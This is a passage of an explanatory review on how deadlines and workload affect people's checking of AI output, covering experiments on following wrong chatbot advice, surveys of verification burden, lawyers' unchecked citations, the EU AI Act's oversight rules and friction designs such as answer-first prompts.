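| Accuracy on the puzzle without it | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The countdown did not make people consult the chatbot more often or follow its wrong answers more often. It lowered their accuracy on the puzzles by 13 points when the chatbot was available, and by about as much when they worked alone.

Time pressure could have had a moderate effect even though the rate of following wrong answers held steady. About three-quarters of the untimed answers already followed the wrong advice, which left limited room for an increase. Some of the rest probably came from people who knew the puzzle or saw the trap at once, and who would have rejected the advice in a hurry too. A very large effect would probably still have been visible, since people in the first experiment followed right answers 92.7% of the time. The countdown may also have changed who chose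 to consult the chatbot, so the timed and untimed rates may describe somewhat different people.

Part of the fall in accuracy also reflects missing answers, because Shaw and Nave scored a puzzle as wrong if time ran out. Participants had 30 seconds to read the puzzle, put it to the chatbot, read the reply and type an answer. Timeouts may also explain why people followed the chatbot's correct answers less often under the countdown, since being hurried is no obvious reason to reject good advice.

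If timeouts counted as not following the advice and explain that whole fall, from 80.3% to 67.4%, then about 16% of the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot ended in a timeout. If timeouts were equally common when the chatbot was wrong, people followed its wrong answers in about 86% of the puzzles they finished, compared with 74.6% without a countdown. This is a guess, but it shows that people could have become more likely to follow wrong answers under a countdown even though the measured rate held steady.

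Shaw and Nave also pooled their experiments to see what people did after the chatbot gave a wrong answer. With no countdown and no bonus, people followed the answer about 76% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle about 18%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong about 6%. Under the countdown, these figures were 80%, 6.2% and 13.8%. The 80% does not match the 72.3% in the table, so Shaw and Nave evidently counted some trials differently in the two analyses.

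In the pooled analysis, the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it were 3.19 times as high under the countdown (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). Shaw and Nave conclude that time pressure increased cognitive surrender. But most of that increase in the odds came from people making fewer corrections. If they had followed wrong answers as often as they did without the countdown, the ratio would still have been about 2.9. Hurried people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers almost as often as unhurried people did, but they usually failed to find the right answer themselves.

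Shaw and Nave did not record participants' first answers, so they could not tell whether someone who typed "10 cents" had copied the chatbot's answer without thinking or had worked on the puzzle and made the same mistake.

### When a faulty chatbot is still worth using

In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, the countdown lowered accuracy by 13.5 points whether people had an accurate chatbot or none. Shaw and Nave say that an accurate chatbot buffers people against time pressure, but people who had one lost just as much accuracy and simply started from a higher level.

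Whether it is sensible to use the chatbot depends heavily on how often it is right. Among the 315 people in the second experiment who consulted it at least twice, participants' accuracy under the countdown was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Timed participants solved 32.6% of the puzzles they did alone. If these figures held for a chatbot of any reliability, this group would do better with it than without it as long as it was right more than about 35% of the time. With no countdown, the same calculation gives about 44%.

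So a deadline can make even a poor chatbot more worth using, because people lose less by giving up their own answer. The calculation is rough, since the people who chose to use the chatbot may differ from those who didn't. It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and it doesn't apply to jobs where a wrong answer is much worse than a late one.

### Pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had no countdown, tested whether incentives and feedback would make people resist wrong answers more. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others received no incentives or feedback.

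Pay and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%, though people still followed most wrong answers. They also followed right answers slightly more often, at 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious.

Higher stakes did not make people more accurate in Johnson's diagnosis task or in Haduong and Smith's review task. Shaw and Nave's puzzles may have been different because effort improves accuracy on them. When people worked without AI, their accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2% with pay and feedback. The feedback also showed people that the chatbot was often wrong, which would give them a reason to check its answers even if the pay had no effect. Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

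Paying people for accuracy seems to help less when they have no way to work out the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people answered questions about small visual details in films. The experimenters chose these questions because AI systems nearly always get them wrong. Wrong AI advice made people less willing to admit they did not know, even when accuracy was rewarded.

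Neither set of experiments combined rewards with a deadline. If people reject wrong answers by working through the puzzle again, pay and feedback might help much less under a 30-second deadline.

### Ten or thirty minutes to argue a case

Much of what people ask chatbots to help with has no single right answer. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 online participants such a task. Each played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused if lawsuits against it were dropped. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and had to write an essay defending their decision.

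Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. In a pilot with no time limit, people took 20 minutes on average. Participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot with access to all seven documents for the first third of their time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. Participants then summarised as many of the documents as they could from memory, for up to seven points.

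| Chatbot available | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

Zhi and colleagues found that people who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes and the worst when given 30. The effect of having the chatbot at different stages depended on the time available (p < 0.001).

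The individual comparisons are less certain. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did clearly better than those who got it late, but not clearly better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores were clearly different. The planned tests compared the groups in pairs, so each comparison included few people. A rough calculation from the published standard errors combines the two groups with access from the start and compares them with the two groups without early access. Those with early access scored about 1.3 points higher at 10 minutes and 1.2 points lower at 30, and each gap is about three times its standard error. The pattern is probably real, although part of the 10-minute gap comes from the low scores of people with late access. They had the chatbot for only about the last three minutes, and 38% of them made little or no use of it.

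Extra time helped people much more if they had started without the chatbot. Twenty more minutes added about 3.0 points to the essays of people who never had the chatbot and 3.9 to those of people who got it late, but only 1.2 for people who had it throughout and 0.7 for those who had it early.

One possible reason is that people who had the chatbot throughout opened fewer documents. With 30 minutes, they opened an average of 2.42 while writing, compared with 3.63 for people who never had it. Afterwards, they remembered fewer of the documents and correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34.0% of them, compared with 44.3%. When asked how they had worked, people with constant access most often mentioned using the chatbot to confirm facts or clear up uncertainties. Some evidently checked by asking the chatbot again instead of going back to the documents.

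People who had the chatbot throughout also added little of their own with more time. Their essays contained only 0.07 more arguments that were absent from the chatbot's replies with 30 minutes than with 10. Essays by people who never had the chatbot contained 2.10 more arguments of their own with the extra time.

Recall was about equally poor in all four 10-minute groups, at around two documents out of seven. People without the chatbot did not have time to take in much of the material either, so using it replaced little reading. The clear loss of recall came with 30 minutes, when people could have read the documents but often relied on the chatbot instead.

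When time was ample, people who wrote alone for 20 minutes and then consulted the chatbot produced less one-sided essays than people who never had access to it, with about as many arguments. Eight of those with late access had at first argued only against the company's offer, then added an average of about two arguments in favour after consulting it.

Zhi and colleagues did not set the chatbot up to give wrong answers, and in testing they found no case of it misrepresenting a document. The lower scores therefore come from relying on the chatbot's selection of material, not from accepting false statements. Someone who has not read the pamphlet cannot tell whether a summary leaves out its main point, so people who had read less would presumably have been less likely to notice an important omission.

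### Counting the steps that AI saves

Writing an essay takes minutes, but programmers may work with an AI tool for hours and accept, edit or discard dozens of suggestions. A simple rate of agreement cannot describe that work, so *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a job a person handed over by comparing what they did with what they would have done without AI.

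They start with a recording of the person's keystrokes, clicks and screen, which software turns into a list of steps such as "edit the layout" or "test the timer". A language model identifies the steps that involved AI. It then replaces each one with the steps an average person would have needed to achieve the same thing by hand. The score is

offloading score = (m − n) / m

where n is the number of steps the person took and m is the number in the imagined version without AI. Suppose a recording has 100 steps, ten of them with AI help, and each of those ten would have taken six steps by hand. The job without AI would have taken 90 + 60 = 150 steps. AI saved 50 of them, so the score is 50/150, or about 0.33.

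In one case, a programmer accepted a set of AI changes that made a web page work on phones. The language model replaced this single step with nine, including finding the right files, editing the layout, trying it at several screen sizes and running tests. Programmers who reviewed samples from their own recordings rated more than 60% of the replacements 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility. But the score depends on the model's guesses and on how finely the software divides the recording into steps.

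Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 freelance programmers build one of four small web applications, such as a break timer or a project planner, using any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four.

| | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 |
| Average number of steps with AI | 17 | 18 |
| Average number of steps without AI | 132 | 157 |
| AI output reused with little change | 25.6% | 11.9% |
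| AI output rejected | 15.6% | 22.8% |

The difference in offloading score was statistically significant (p = 0.018). The programmers with one hour did not turn to AI more often, but they seem to have handed over larger pieces of work each time. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that each AI-assisted step replaced about eight manual steps in the one-hour group and about five in the four-hour group. The one-hour group also asked for more finished code and less help with planning.

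The groups did not clearly differ on other measures. AI wrote 15.2% of the final code in the one-hour group and 5.2% in the four-hour group (p = 0.072), but the share varied a lot between people. The groups' ratings of mental demand were almost identical.

Using this result as evidence about time pressure is somewhat circular. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research that included several of the experiments with automated advice, that time pressure increases reliance, and they used the deadline to test their score. If the score had not differed between the groups, they would have had reason to blame the score. They attribute the unclear results from the other measures to weaknesses in those measures, but a sceptic could take them as signs that the deadline had a modest effect.

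A higher score also does not mean more mistakes, because the score counts the steps that AI saved whether its code was right or wrong. The researchers did not report how many faults the finished programs contained. The one-hour group may have delegated sensibly, since the tools could write a simple timer faster than its members could.

To test how well people understood their own programs, the researchers asked them ten questions, such as how the program stored its data. People with higher offloading scores were only slightly less likely to reach a basic level of understanding (a correlation of −0.145, which could easily be chance with 40 people). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out a group with fairly high offloading scores and good understanding. But they chose that group because it did not fit the pattern, so the stronger figure needs testing on new data.

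Five of the 11 people in the excluded group said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build. One described planning back and forth with the model to avoid being limited "to one line of thinking". The people in this group delegated a lot of work and still learned how the result worked.

### Lack of time as a stated reason

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Time pressure was among the reasons the workers gave for not thinking critically about the AI's output. They also said that they did not see doing so as part of their job, did not realise the output needed scrutiny, or found the output hard to improve. Workers reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their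 own ability.

These answers show that people recognise lack of time as a reason, but they are weaker evidence of how often it is the cause. "I had no time" may be easier to admit than "I didn't care", and someone who never thought of checking may come up with a reason only when surveyed. Such accounts can also be wrong, as with the pilots who "remembered" instrument readings that had never appeared.

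In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), based on 1,149 responses, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, links this gap to the rush to release new features, though that is its own interpretation of the figures. A developer who skips checks only on trivial changes would also fall outside the 48% without doing anything unsafe.

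The effort of checking may matter as much as the deadline. In the same survey, 38% of developers said that AI code took more effort to review than code from colleagues. According to ITPro, 61% agreed that it often looks correct but isn't reliable. Under the earlier inequality, developers would then have less reason to check, even with the same deadline, because a check would take longer and be less likely to find the error.

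Some people who are short of time respond by not delegating at all. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), 37% of the product managers without a management role said they had too little time to experiment with AI. A few said that having to validate its output made it impractical to use. A study of only current AI users would miss these people.

Self-reports have some value for predicting behaviour. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a questionnaire on habits such as verifying AI output and its sources. People with higher scores verified answers more often and in more ways, and they checked facts more accurately. But Zhi and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between conditions, even though their essays differed a great deal. A questionnaire may therefore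 identify people who generally check more but fail to detect when a particular situation makes someone check less.

A recording shows what people did but not why. Padmakumar and colleagues collected evidence of both. Of seven programmers with high offloading scores and poor understanding of their programs, four said they could have done the work themselves but used AI out of habit or to finish faster. In follow-up interviews, people from this group said they had not known some features were in their program, or had asked for a "typical" version of a feature and never verified what they got. The group was small, and habit and speed were counted as one category, so these results cannot show how much of the unchecked work was due to the deadline.

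People also hurry when nobody imposes a time limit. Zhi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who spent little time on a writing task were more influenced by an opinionated AI writing assistant. Haste may have made them easier to influence, or people who cared less about the topic may have written faster and accepted more suggestions.

### Less work of their own

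In the puzzle and programming experiments, time pressure hardly changed how much people used AI. People consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles with or without a countdown, and the programmers took 17 or 18 steps with AI whether they had one hour or four. But under time pressure, people did less of the work themselves. They corrected fewer wrong answers, wrote and tested less by hand, and rejected less of what the AI produced. The essay experiment fits this pattern, because people who started alone needed the longer time to develop arguments that the chatbot had not given them. An employer who monitored only how often staff opened an assistant would probably not notice the effect of a deadline.

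It is less clear whether participants delegated unsafely. Of the three teams, only Shaw and Nave planted errors, and their puzzles take seconds to check once a person sees the trap. The programming tasks were much closer to ordinary work, but nobody counted the faults. A more decisive experiment would plant a few serious faults in an assistant's code, vary the deadline, and record whether programmers run tests and read the changes or approve them without checking. It would also need a group working without AI, which the trial of chatbot advice for physicians in Pakistan lacked.

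## Workplaces that leave too little time to check

Researchers set the time limit in the experiments, but at work the minutes a person has for each item depend on the quotas and staffing levels that managers set and the deadlines that clients and courts set. These limits are often in place before the person sees the first item. A tool that speeds up drafting can lead managers to change quotas and staffing levels.

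### How faster drafts shorten each check

AI lets a team produce drafts faster, and managers respond by raising targets or leaving posts unfilled. Each person then has more drafts to review in the same working day and less time for each. More errors get through, and correcting them takes time from later reviews.

In an invented example, a bank employee spends six hours a day reviewing loan assessments. When analysts wrote them by hand, 20 arrived each day. An AI system now drafts them, and the bank expects the reviewer to approve or correct 60. Suppose that 5% of assessments contain a serious error in both cases, and that an error takes six minutes to find on average. Lijo's search formula then gives these results:

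| | 20 a day | 60 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for each assessment | 18 | 6 |
| Errors in the day's assessments | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that the reviewer finds a given error | 95% | 63% |
| Errors that get through per day | 0.05 | 1.1 |

The volume has tripled, but about 22 times as many errors get through. To keep the share of faulty assessments from rising, the AI would have to be wrong in only about 0.7% of drafts.

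The effect on later days depends on how long errors take to correct. If the reviewer spends 30 minutes the next day on each missed error, the time per assessment falls from 6 minutes to about 5.4 and stays there. If each error takes two hours, the reviewer has 3.8 minutes per assessment on the second day, 2.8 on the third and less than two by the fifth, and the time keeps falling towards zero. At 20 assessments a day, two-hour corrections would take an average of only about six minutes a day.

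However well the reviewer uses those six minutes, the bank sets the pace.

### Whether targets really rise

Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned an October 2026 poll of 1,068 people, described in EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*. Among those who used AI, 46% said their employer expected them to handle more work after they started using it, and 5% said less. ResumeTemplates.com, a website for jobseekers, surveyed 1,250 corporate workers in February, according to In Business' *Artificial Intelligence, Workload, and Productivity Expectations*. Nearly half said leaders mention AI when assigning extra responsibilities (Allwork.Space, 2026).

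Pressure to do more can build without anyone announcing a new target. Morris, in *Research Finds Generative AI Leads to More Work, Not Less*, describes responsibilities piling up without any formal discussion. A software practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that because AI lets you do more, "you feel like you need to do more".

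Other evidence counts against a simple loop. In the Hubstaff poll, 39% of the AI users who saved time said they finished work earlier, and only 26% put the time into additional tasks. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked workers how their hours and output had changed, and found almost no correlation between the two (0.008). If saved time automatically turned into extra output, the people who saved the most time should have reported the largest increases in output. But the person who saves time on a draft is often not the person who reviews it, so a survey of individual users could miss a growing backlog for reviewers.

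None of these surveys recorded minutes per item, so the claim that higher targets lead to shorter checks is based on arithmetic and on what people say they do. Hackathon participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) said they could not always keep to their own checking standards, and checking appeared to be among the first steps they cut. Hackathons are an extreme case because teams have to build and present something in a very short time.

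Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that if expert reviewers resign, employers may replace them with junior staff who trust AI output more and approve it faster. The faster approvals would look like an improvement on a dashboard that counts them.

### The verification burden

Researchers use the term "verification burden" for the time and effort people spend deciding whether AI output is good enough to use. In Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Feigh traces this burden to a double bind that the engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which automation makes the practical decisions while a person keeps the responsibility. She adds that people who find an error have to correct the output and check it again, while those who find none can feel they have wasted their time.

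The burden of checking doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that better models can help with checking, but can also produce more interconnected material and lead people to work in fields they know less well.

Several companies have surveyed workers about this, and most of them sell software that they present as part of the solution. Glean, which sells workplace AI, published its results in *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) and *The hidden work of making AI usable*. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, published its own in *Companies Are Leaving AI Gains on the Table* (2026). Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* gives figures from two software companies, Sage (accounting) and Foxit (documents).

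| Sponsor | Respondents | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Glean | 6,000 people who work mostly on computers | 2.2 hours a week supervising AI output and 1.7 debugging it |
| Workday | 3,200 AI users at large companies | Nearly 40% of the time saved goes on rework, including checking |
| Hubstaff | AI users among 1,068 US workers | 45% spend an hour or more a week on colleagues' AI output |
| Sage | Finance professionals | 48% spend 15 or more hours a week on verification |
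| Foxit | Executives and other users | 4 hours 20 minutes a week for executives, 3 hours 50 minutes for others |

The figures differ so much that they almost certainly measure different things. Finance staff would check accounts without AI too, so some of Sage's 15 hours may be ordinary work. Estimates of the time AI saves are just as uncertain. Glean's respondents reported saving 11 hours a week on average, but *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a university survey of 38,375 US adults, found that only 9% of workers save eight hours or more. Not everyone feels burdened, either. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reports that most people who use AI frequently notice no change in mental effort.

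Long hours of checking may show that people are being careful, so they aren't a sign of unsafe delegation. Unchecked work is the greater worry. Glean reports that 69% of AI users admit to passing on work they had not adequately reviewed, did not understand or could not defend, but its count includes people who used unapproved tools or blamed AI for their own mistakes. On a narrower measure, 41% sometimes deliver work they could not explain. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI have relied on its output without evaluating it, though this would include someone who did so once with a trivial email. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, found that people used 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor edits. That could mean that the outputs were good or that nobody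 looked closely.

### Review time in software and radiology

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that software should be among the easier cases for checking AI output because programmers can run automated tests, whereas in healthcare people have to do more of the checking themselves. Even so, Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, found from screen recordings that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, so reviewing explains only part of the delay. The tools dated from early 2025, and both figures may be very different with current tools.

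It is unclear whether AI saves time in radiology. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, describe a review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time found that AI saved some, but when the reviewers pooled comparable studies, they found no significant effect. More than half of the 48 studies had a declared or potential conflict of interest. Can and Nawabi (2026), in *Between automation and alienation*, warn that hospitals may turn efficiency gains into productivity targets. If a hospital raises its targets because it expects AI to save time, and the AI saves none, radiologists will have less time for each scan.

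Disagreeing with the AI can also take longer than agreeing with it. Parikh and Lexa report that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they rejected a finding that the AI flagged. They also cite data suggesting that people blame radiologists more for missing an abnormality if the AI detected it. A radiologist who is behind schedule therefore has two reasons to go along with a false alarm, even without trusting the system.

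### Lawyers who blamed the clock

Some lawyers have told courts that they were short of time or in a hurry when they failed to check ChatGPT's output. In *Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)* (2025), an Australian case, a lawyer had filed submissions citing decisions that did not exist. He told the court that he had been short of time and in poor health, so he had asked ChatGPT for a summary of cases and used it without checking the details because it read well. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner said that in his haste to file two motions he had not verified citations from ChatGPT. The judge reprimanded him and two colleagues and removed them from the case.

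These explanations are weak evidence that a shortage of time caused the errors, though they may be true. A lawyer facing punishment, like the surveyed knowledge workers, may find lack of time the easiest reason to admit. The Australian lawyer also gave three reasons, and the fluency of the summary might have caused the error on its own. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that made the problem famous, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT said he had not realised that it could invent cases.

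Court records also omit lawyers who met the same deadlines and checked their citations, because those lawyers never have to explain themselves to a judge. If 80% of lawyers who file invented citations said they were busy, that would mean little when 80% of all lawyers are busy. Comparing the same lawyers' filings in heavy and light weeks, using a firm's own records, would give better evidence.

According to Irons et al. (2026), well-publicised legal cases prompted policies that make the user responsible for the accuracy of AI answers. These policies give users more to lose from an error but no extra time to check.

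### Caseload limits, second readers and audits

The most direct remedy is to give each person fewer items. If the bank hired a second reviewer and split the 60 assessments, each reviewer would have 12 minutes per assessment, and together they would let through about 0.4 errors a day instead of 1.1. Parikh and Lexa cite several studies that support limiting workloads to reduce medical errors. They also repeat a warning that AI may only delay the problem if radiologists already have more work than they can safely handle. Can and Nawabi suggest workload caps and protected breaks where AI leaves radiologists with nothing but difficult cases and constant oversight, but give no figures for how well either works.

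Time set aside for checking is easily lost. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials, recommends that universities assign the checking to a named tutor and count it as part of that tutor's workload. It also recommends logging the time spent and the changes made on each item, so that universities can notice a decline in checking before students receive the material. The log must comply with legal limits on monitoring workers. More time also doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors. The physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice even with more than twelve minutes per case.

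The bank could instead have both reviewers read all 60 assessments, at six minutes each. If they search independently, each misses 37% of the errors and both miss about 14%, which again lets through 0.4 errors a day. In this model, only the total time spent on each assessment matters, so two people spending three minutes each would catch no more errors than one person spending six. In practice, a second reader may spot errors that the first would never have found, or either may relax because the other is also checking.

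An AI system costs less as a second reader, but the person it is helping can repeat its mistakes. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI answers, some with an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, people using it caught 20.6% of mistakes, while people working alone caught 36.7%. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the assistant helped when it was right.

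Sampling audits, in which someone rechecks a few finished items thoroughly, are better for measuring errors than for catching them. Suppose an auditor spends 18 minutes on each of three loan assessments a day. Over 20 working days, the auditor would find about one of the 22 errors that got through, too few to tell whether reviewing had improved or worsened. Planting known errors shows this more clearly. Out of 20 planted errors, a reviewer with six minutes per assessment would catch about 13, and one with 18 minutes would catch 19. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Feigh notes that airport screeners miss unusual threats more often because they come to assume there are none.

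What managers measure may also affect how carefully workers use AI. In Glean's survey, 74% of workers whose employers measured only productivity admitted to at least one of the survey's kinds of careless AI use, compared with 64% of those whose employers also measured quality. Employers that measure quality probably differ in other ways, so the measurement may account for less than the ten-point gap. *AI Debt* proposes review gates, which hold work back until someone has checked it, and rights for the people who receive the work. These would shift some of the burden back to whoever skipped the check.

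### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and assessing creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

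The Act originally would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Reviewers will not gain a right to enough time on either date. Article 14 sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. It mainly governs how developers build a system, whereas the employer decides how many cases each person handles. Article 26 requires employers that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator or court could decide that "support" includes time, but this is not explicit in the text. The bank could train its reviewer, provide a button for rejecting the AI's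 assessment and still expect 60 decisions a day. Even the rule on biometric matches, which requires a second person, doesn't specify how long either person should look.

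## Slowing the user down: delays, own answers first and confirmation prompts

Even if an employer leaves workers little time for checking, the developer of an assistant can add friction, which is a deliberate step that makes accepting an output take more time or effort. Friction may prompt people to think before they accept, but it takes time that hurried people lack.

### How friction could make people check

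Suppose a developer wanted to stop the hospital pharmacist from approving the dangerous prescription. The assistant could wait 30 seconds before answering, to give the pharmacist time to form a view. It could ask for the pharmacist's own answer first, so any disagreement with the AI would be obvious. It could hide its advice until the pharmacist clicked a button, so people who could manage alone would do so. It could lock the approval button until the pharmacist had opened the antibiotic's entry in the drug reference. Or it could show a confirmation prompt asking whether the pharmacist was sure.

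When an AI assistant's answer is delayed, a pharmacist loses less time by stopping to think, because they have to wait anyway. But this only works if the pharmacist has nothing else to do. With ten other prescriptions to clear, they would probably open the next one and come back when the answer was ready.

Users who answer first spend the full time needed to work out an answer, but the AI does not influence their initial judgement. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts may pay less attention to advice once they have put effort into their own decision. The locked button forces the pharmacist to make the two-minute check every time, and it is the only one of the five measures that puts the missing evidence on the screen. A confirmation prompt takes a second or two but adds no information if its wording is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

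### The first experiment on cognitive forcing

Doctors tried slowing down their decisions to avoid mistaken diagnoses before anyone applied the idea to AI. They used checklists, pauses before settling on a diagnosis, and requirements to rule out an alternative. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, intuitive judgement and push people to reason deliberately.

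Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. For each picture of a meal, their 199 online participants had to name the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers with an explanation and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

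Some participants saw the AI's advice at once, in some cases with a note when its confidence was low. Others saw it after a 30-second wait, after giving their own answer, or only if they clicked a button. Some worked without AI. The paper describes no time limit.

| | Advice at once | Advice with friction | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Named the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
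| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | not applicable |

Friction reduced the rate of following wrong advice by 16 percentage points, or 0.36 standard deviations, a modest effect. People with friction still did much worse than people with no AI on meals where the AI's advice was wrong. The effects of the three kinds of friction did not clearly differ.

Overall accuracy rose by only one point. About a quarter of the meals came with wrong advice, so the 19-point gain on those meals alone would have raised it by nearly five. A rough calculation suggests that people who faced friction were about five points less accurate when the advice was right. Friction would therefore be worth adding mainly where following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

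Participants rated the versions with friction as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these versions slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though these differences were not clear. People who did well when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable it is. But people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less, so part of the pattern may come from catching errors rather than from the friction.

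The researchers also compared participants by "need for cognition", meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The two groups gained about equally on naming the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The people who enjoy effortful thinking liked the friction less than the others did.

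Results in other settings are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition.

### A wait can look like thought

Delaying a chatbot's reply may make users think more highly of the answer instead of making them more careful. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do short writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that started to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The model was always the same, and the paper describes no deadline. The length of the wait did not change how people used the chatbot, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and useful. Many participants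 took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

A developer who adds a delay to encourage checking might therefore make the answer seem more trustworthy. Tan and colleagues measured opinions and planted no errors, so they did not test whether people followed more wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues showed the message "AI is processing the image" during their wait, which could have given the same impression. A message asking the user to look at the case in the meantime might avoid this, though neither experiment tried one.

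Users may also stop using an assistant that responds slowly. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants said they would use the version of the agent that responded fastest, and they rejected the slowest.

### Friction in writing with a chatbot

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction on 24 people, who wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power, with no deadline. One version of the chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies about half as long as the prompt. A second asked users to draft their own response before it replied. A third showed its reply only while the user held down four keys, and a fourth hid its reply after every 15 seconds of reading. A fifth gave its reply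 one sentence at a time, and the sixth replied only with questions.

With an ordinary chatbot, the task took an average of 3.15 minutes. The version with the minimum prompt length added 3.41 minutes, and the one that asked questions added 2.96. All six versions took longer on average than writing without AI. A person in a hurry would have finished sooner by writing the paragraph alone, which isn't necessarily a bad outcome but defeats the purpose of the assistant.

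Participants did not always spend the extra effort on the writing. One met the minimum length by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A third complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". People who had to uncover the text repeatedly said they were busy coping with its disappearance.

The version that asked questions seems to have kept people most involved. After an arithmetic exercise meant to clear their short-term memory, participants tried to reproduce what they had written. They recalled 38% of their text after using the ordinary chatbot, about 78% after using the version that asked questions and 88% after writing alone. But one participant who already had an argument and wanted supporting facts found the questions frustrating. Drafting a response first, which is closest to the answer-first designs in other experiments,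 caused the smallest rise in frustration but did not improve recall. Chen and Gero didn't measure whether people caught errors, so better recall is only indirect evidence that friction would make people check.

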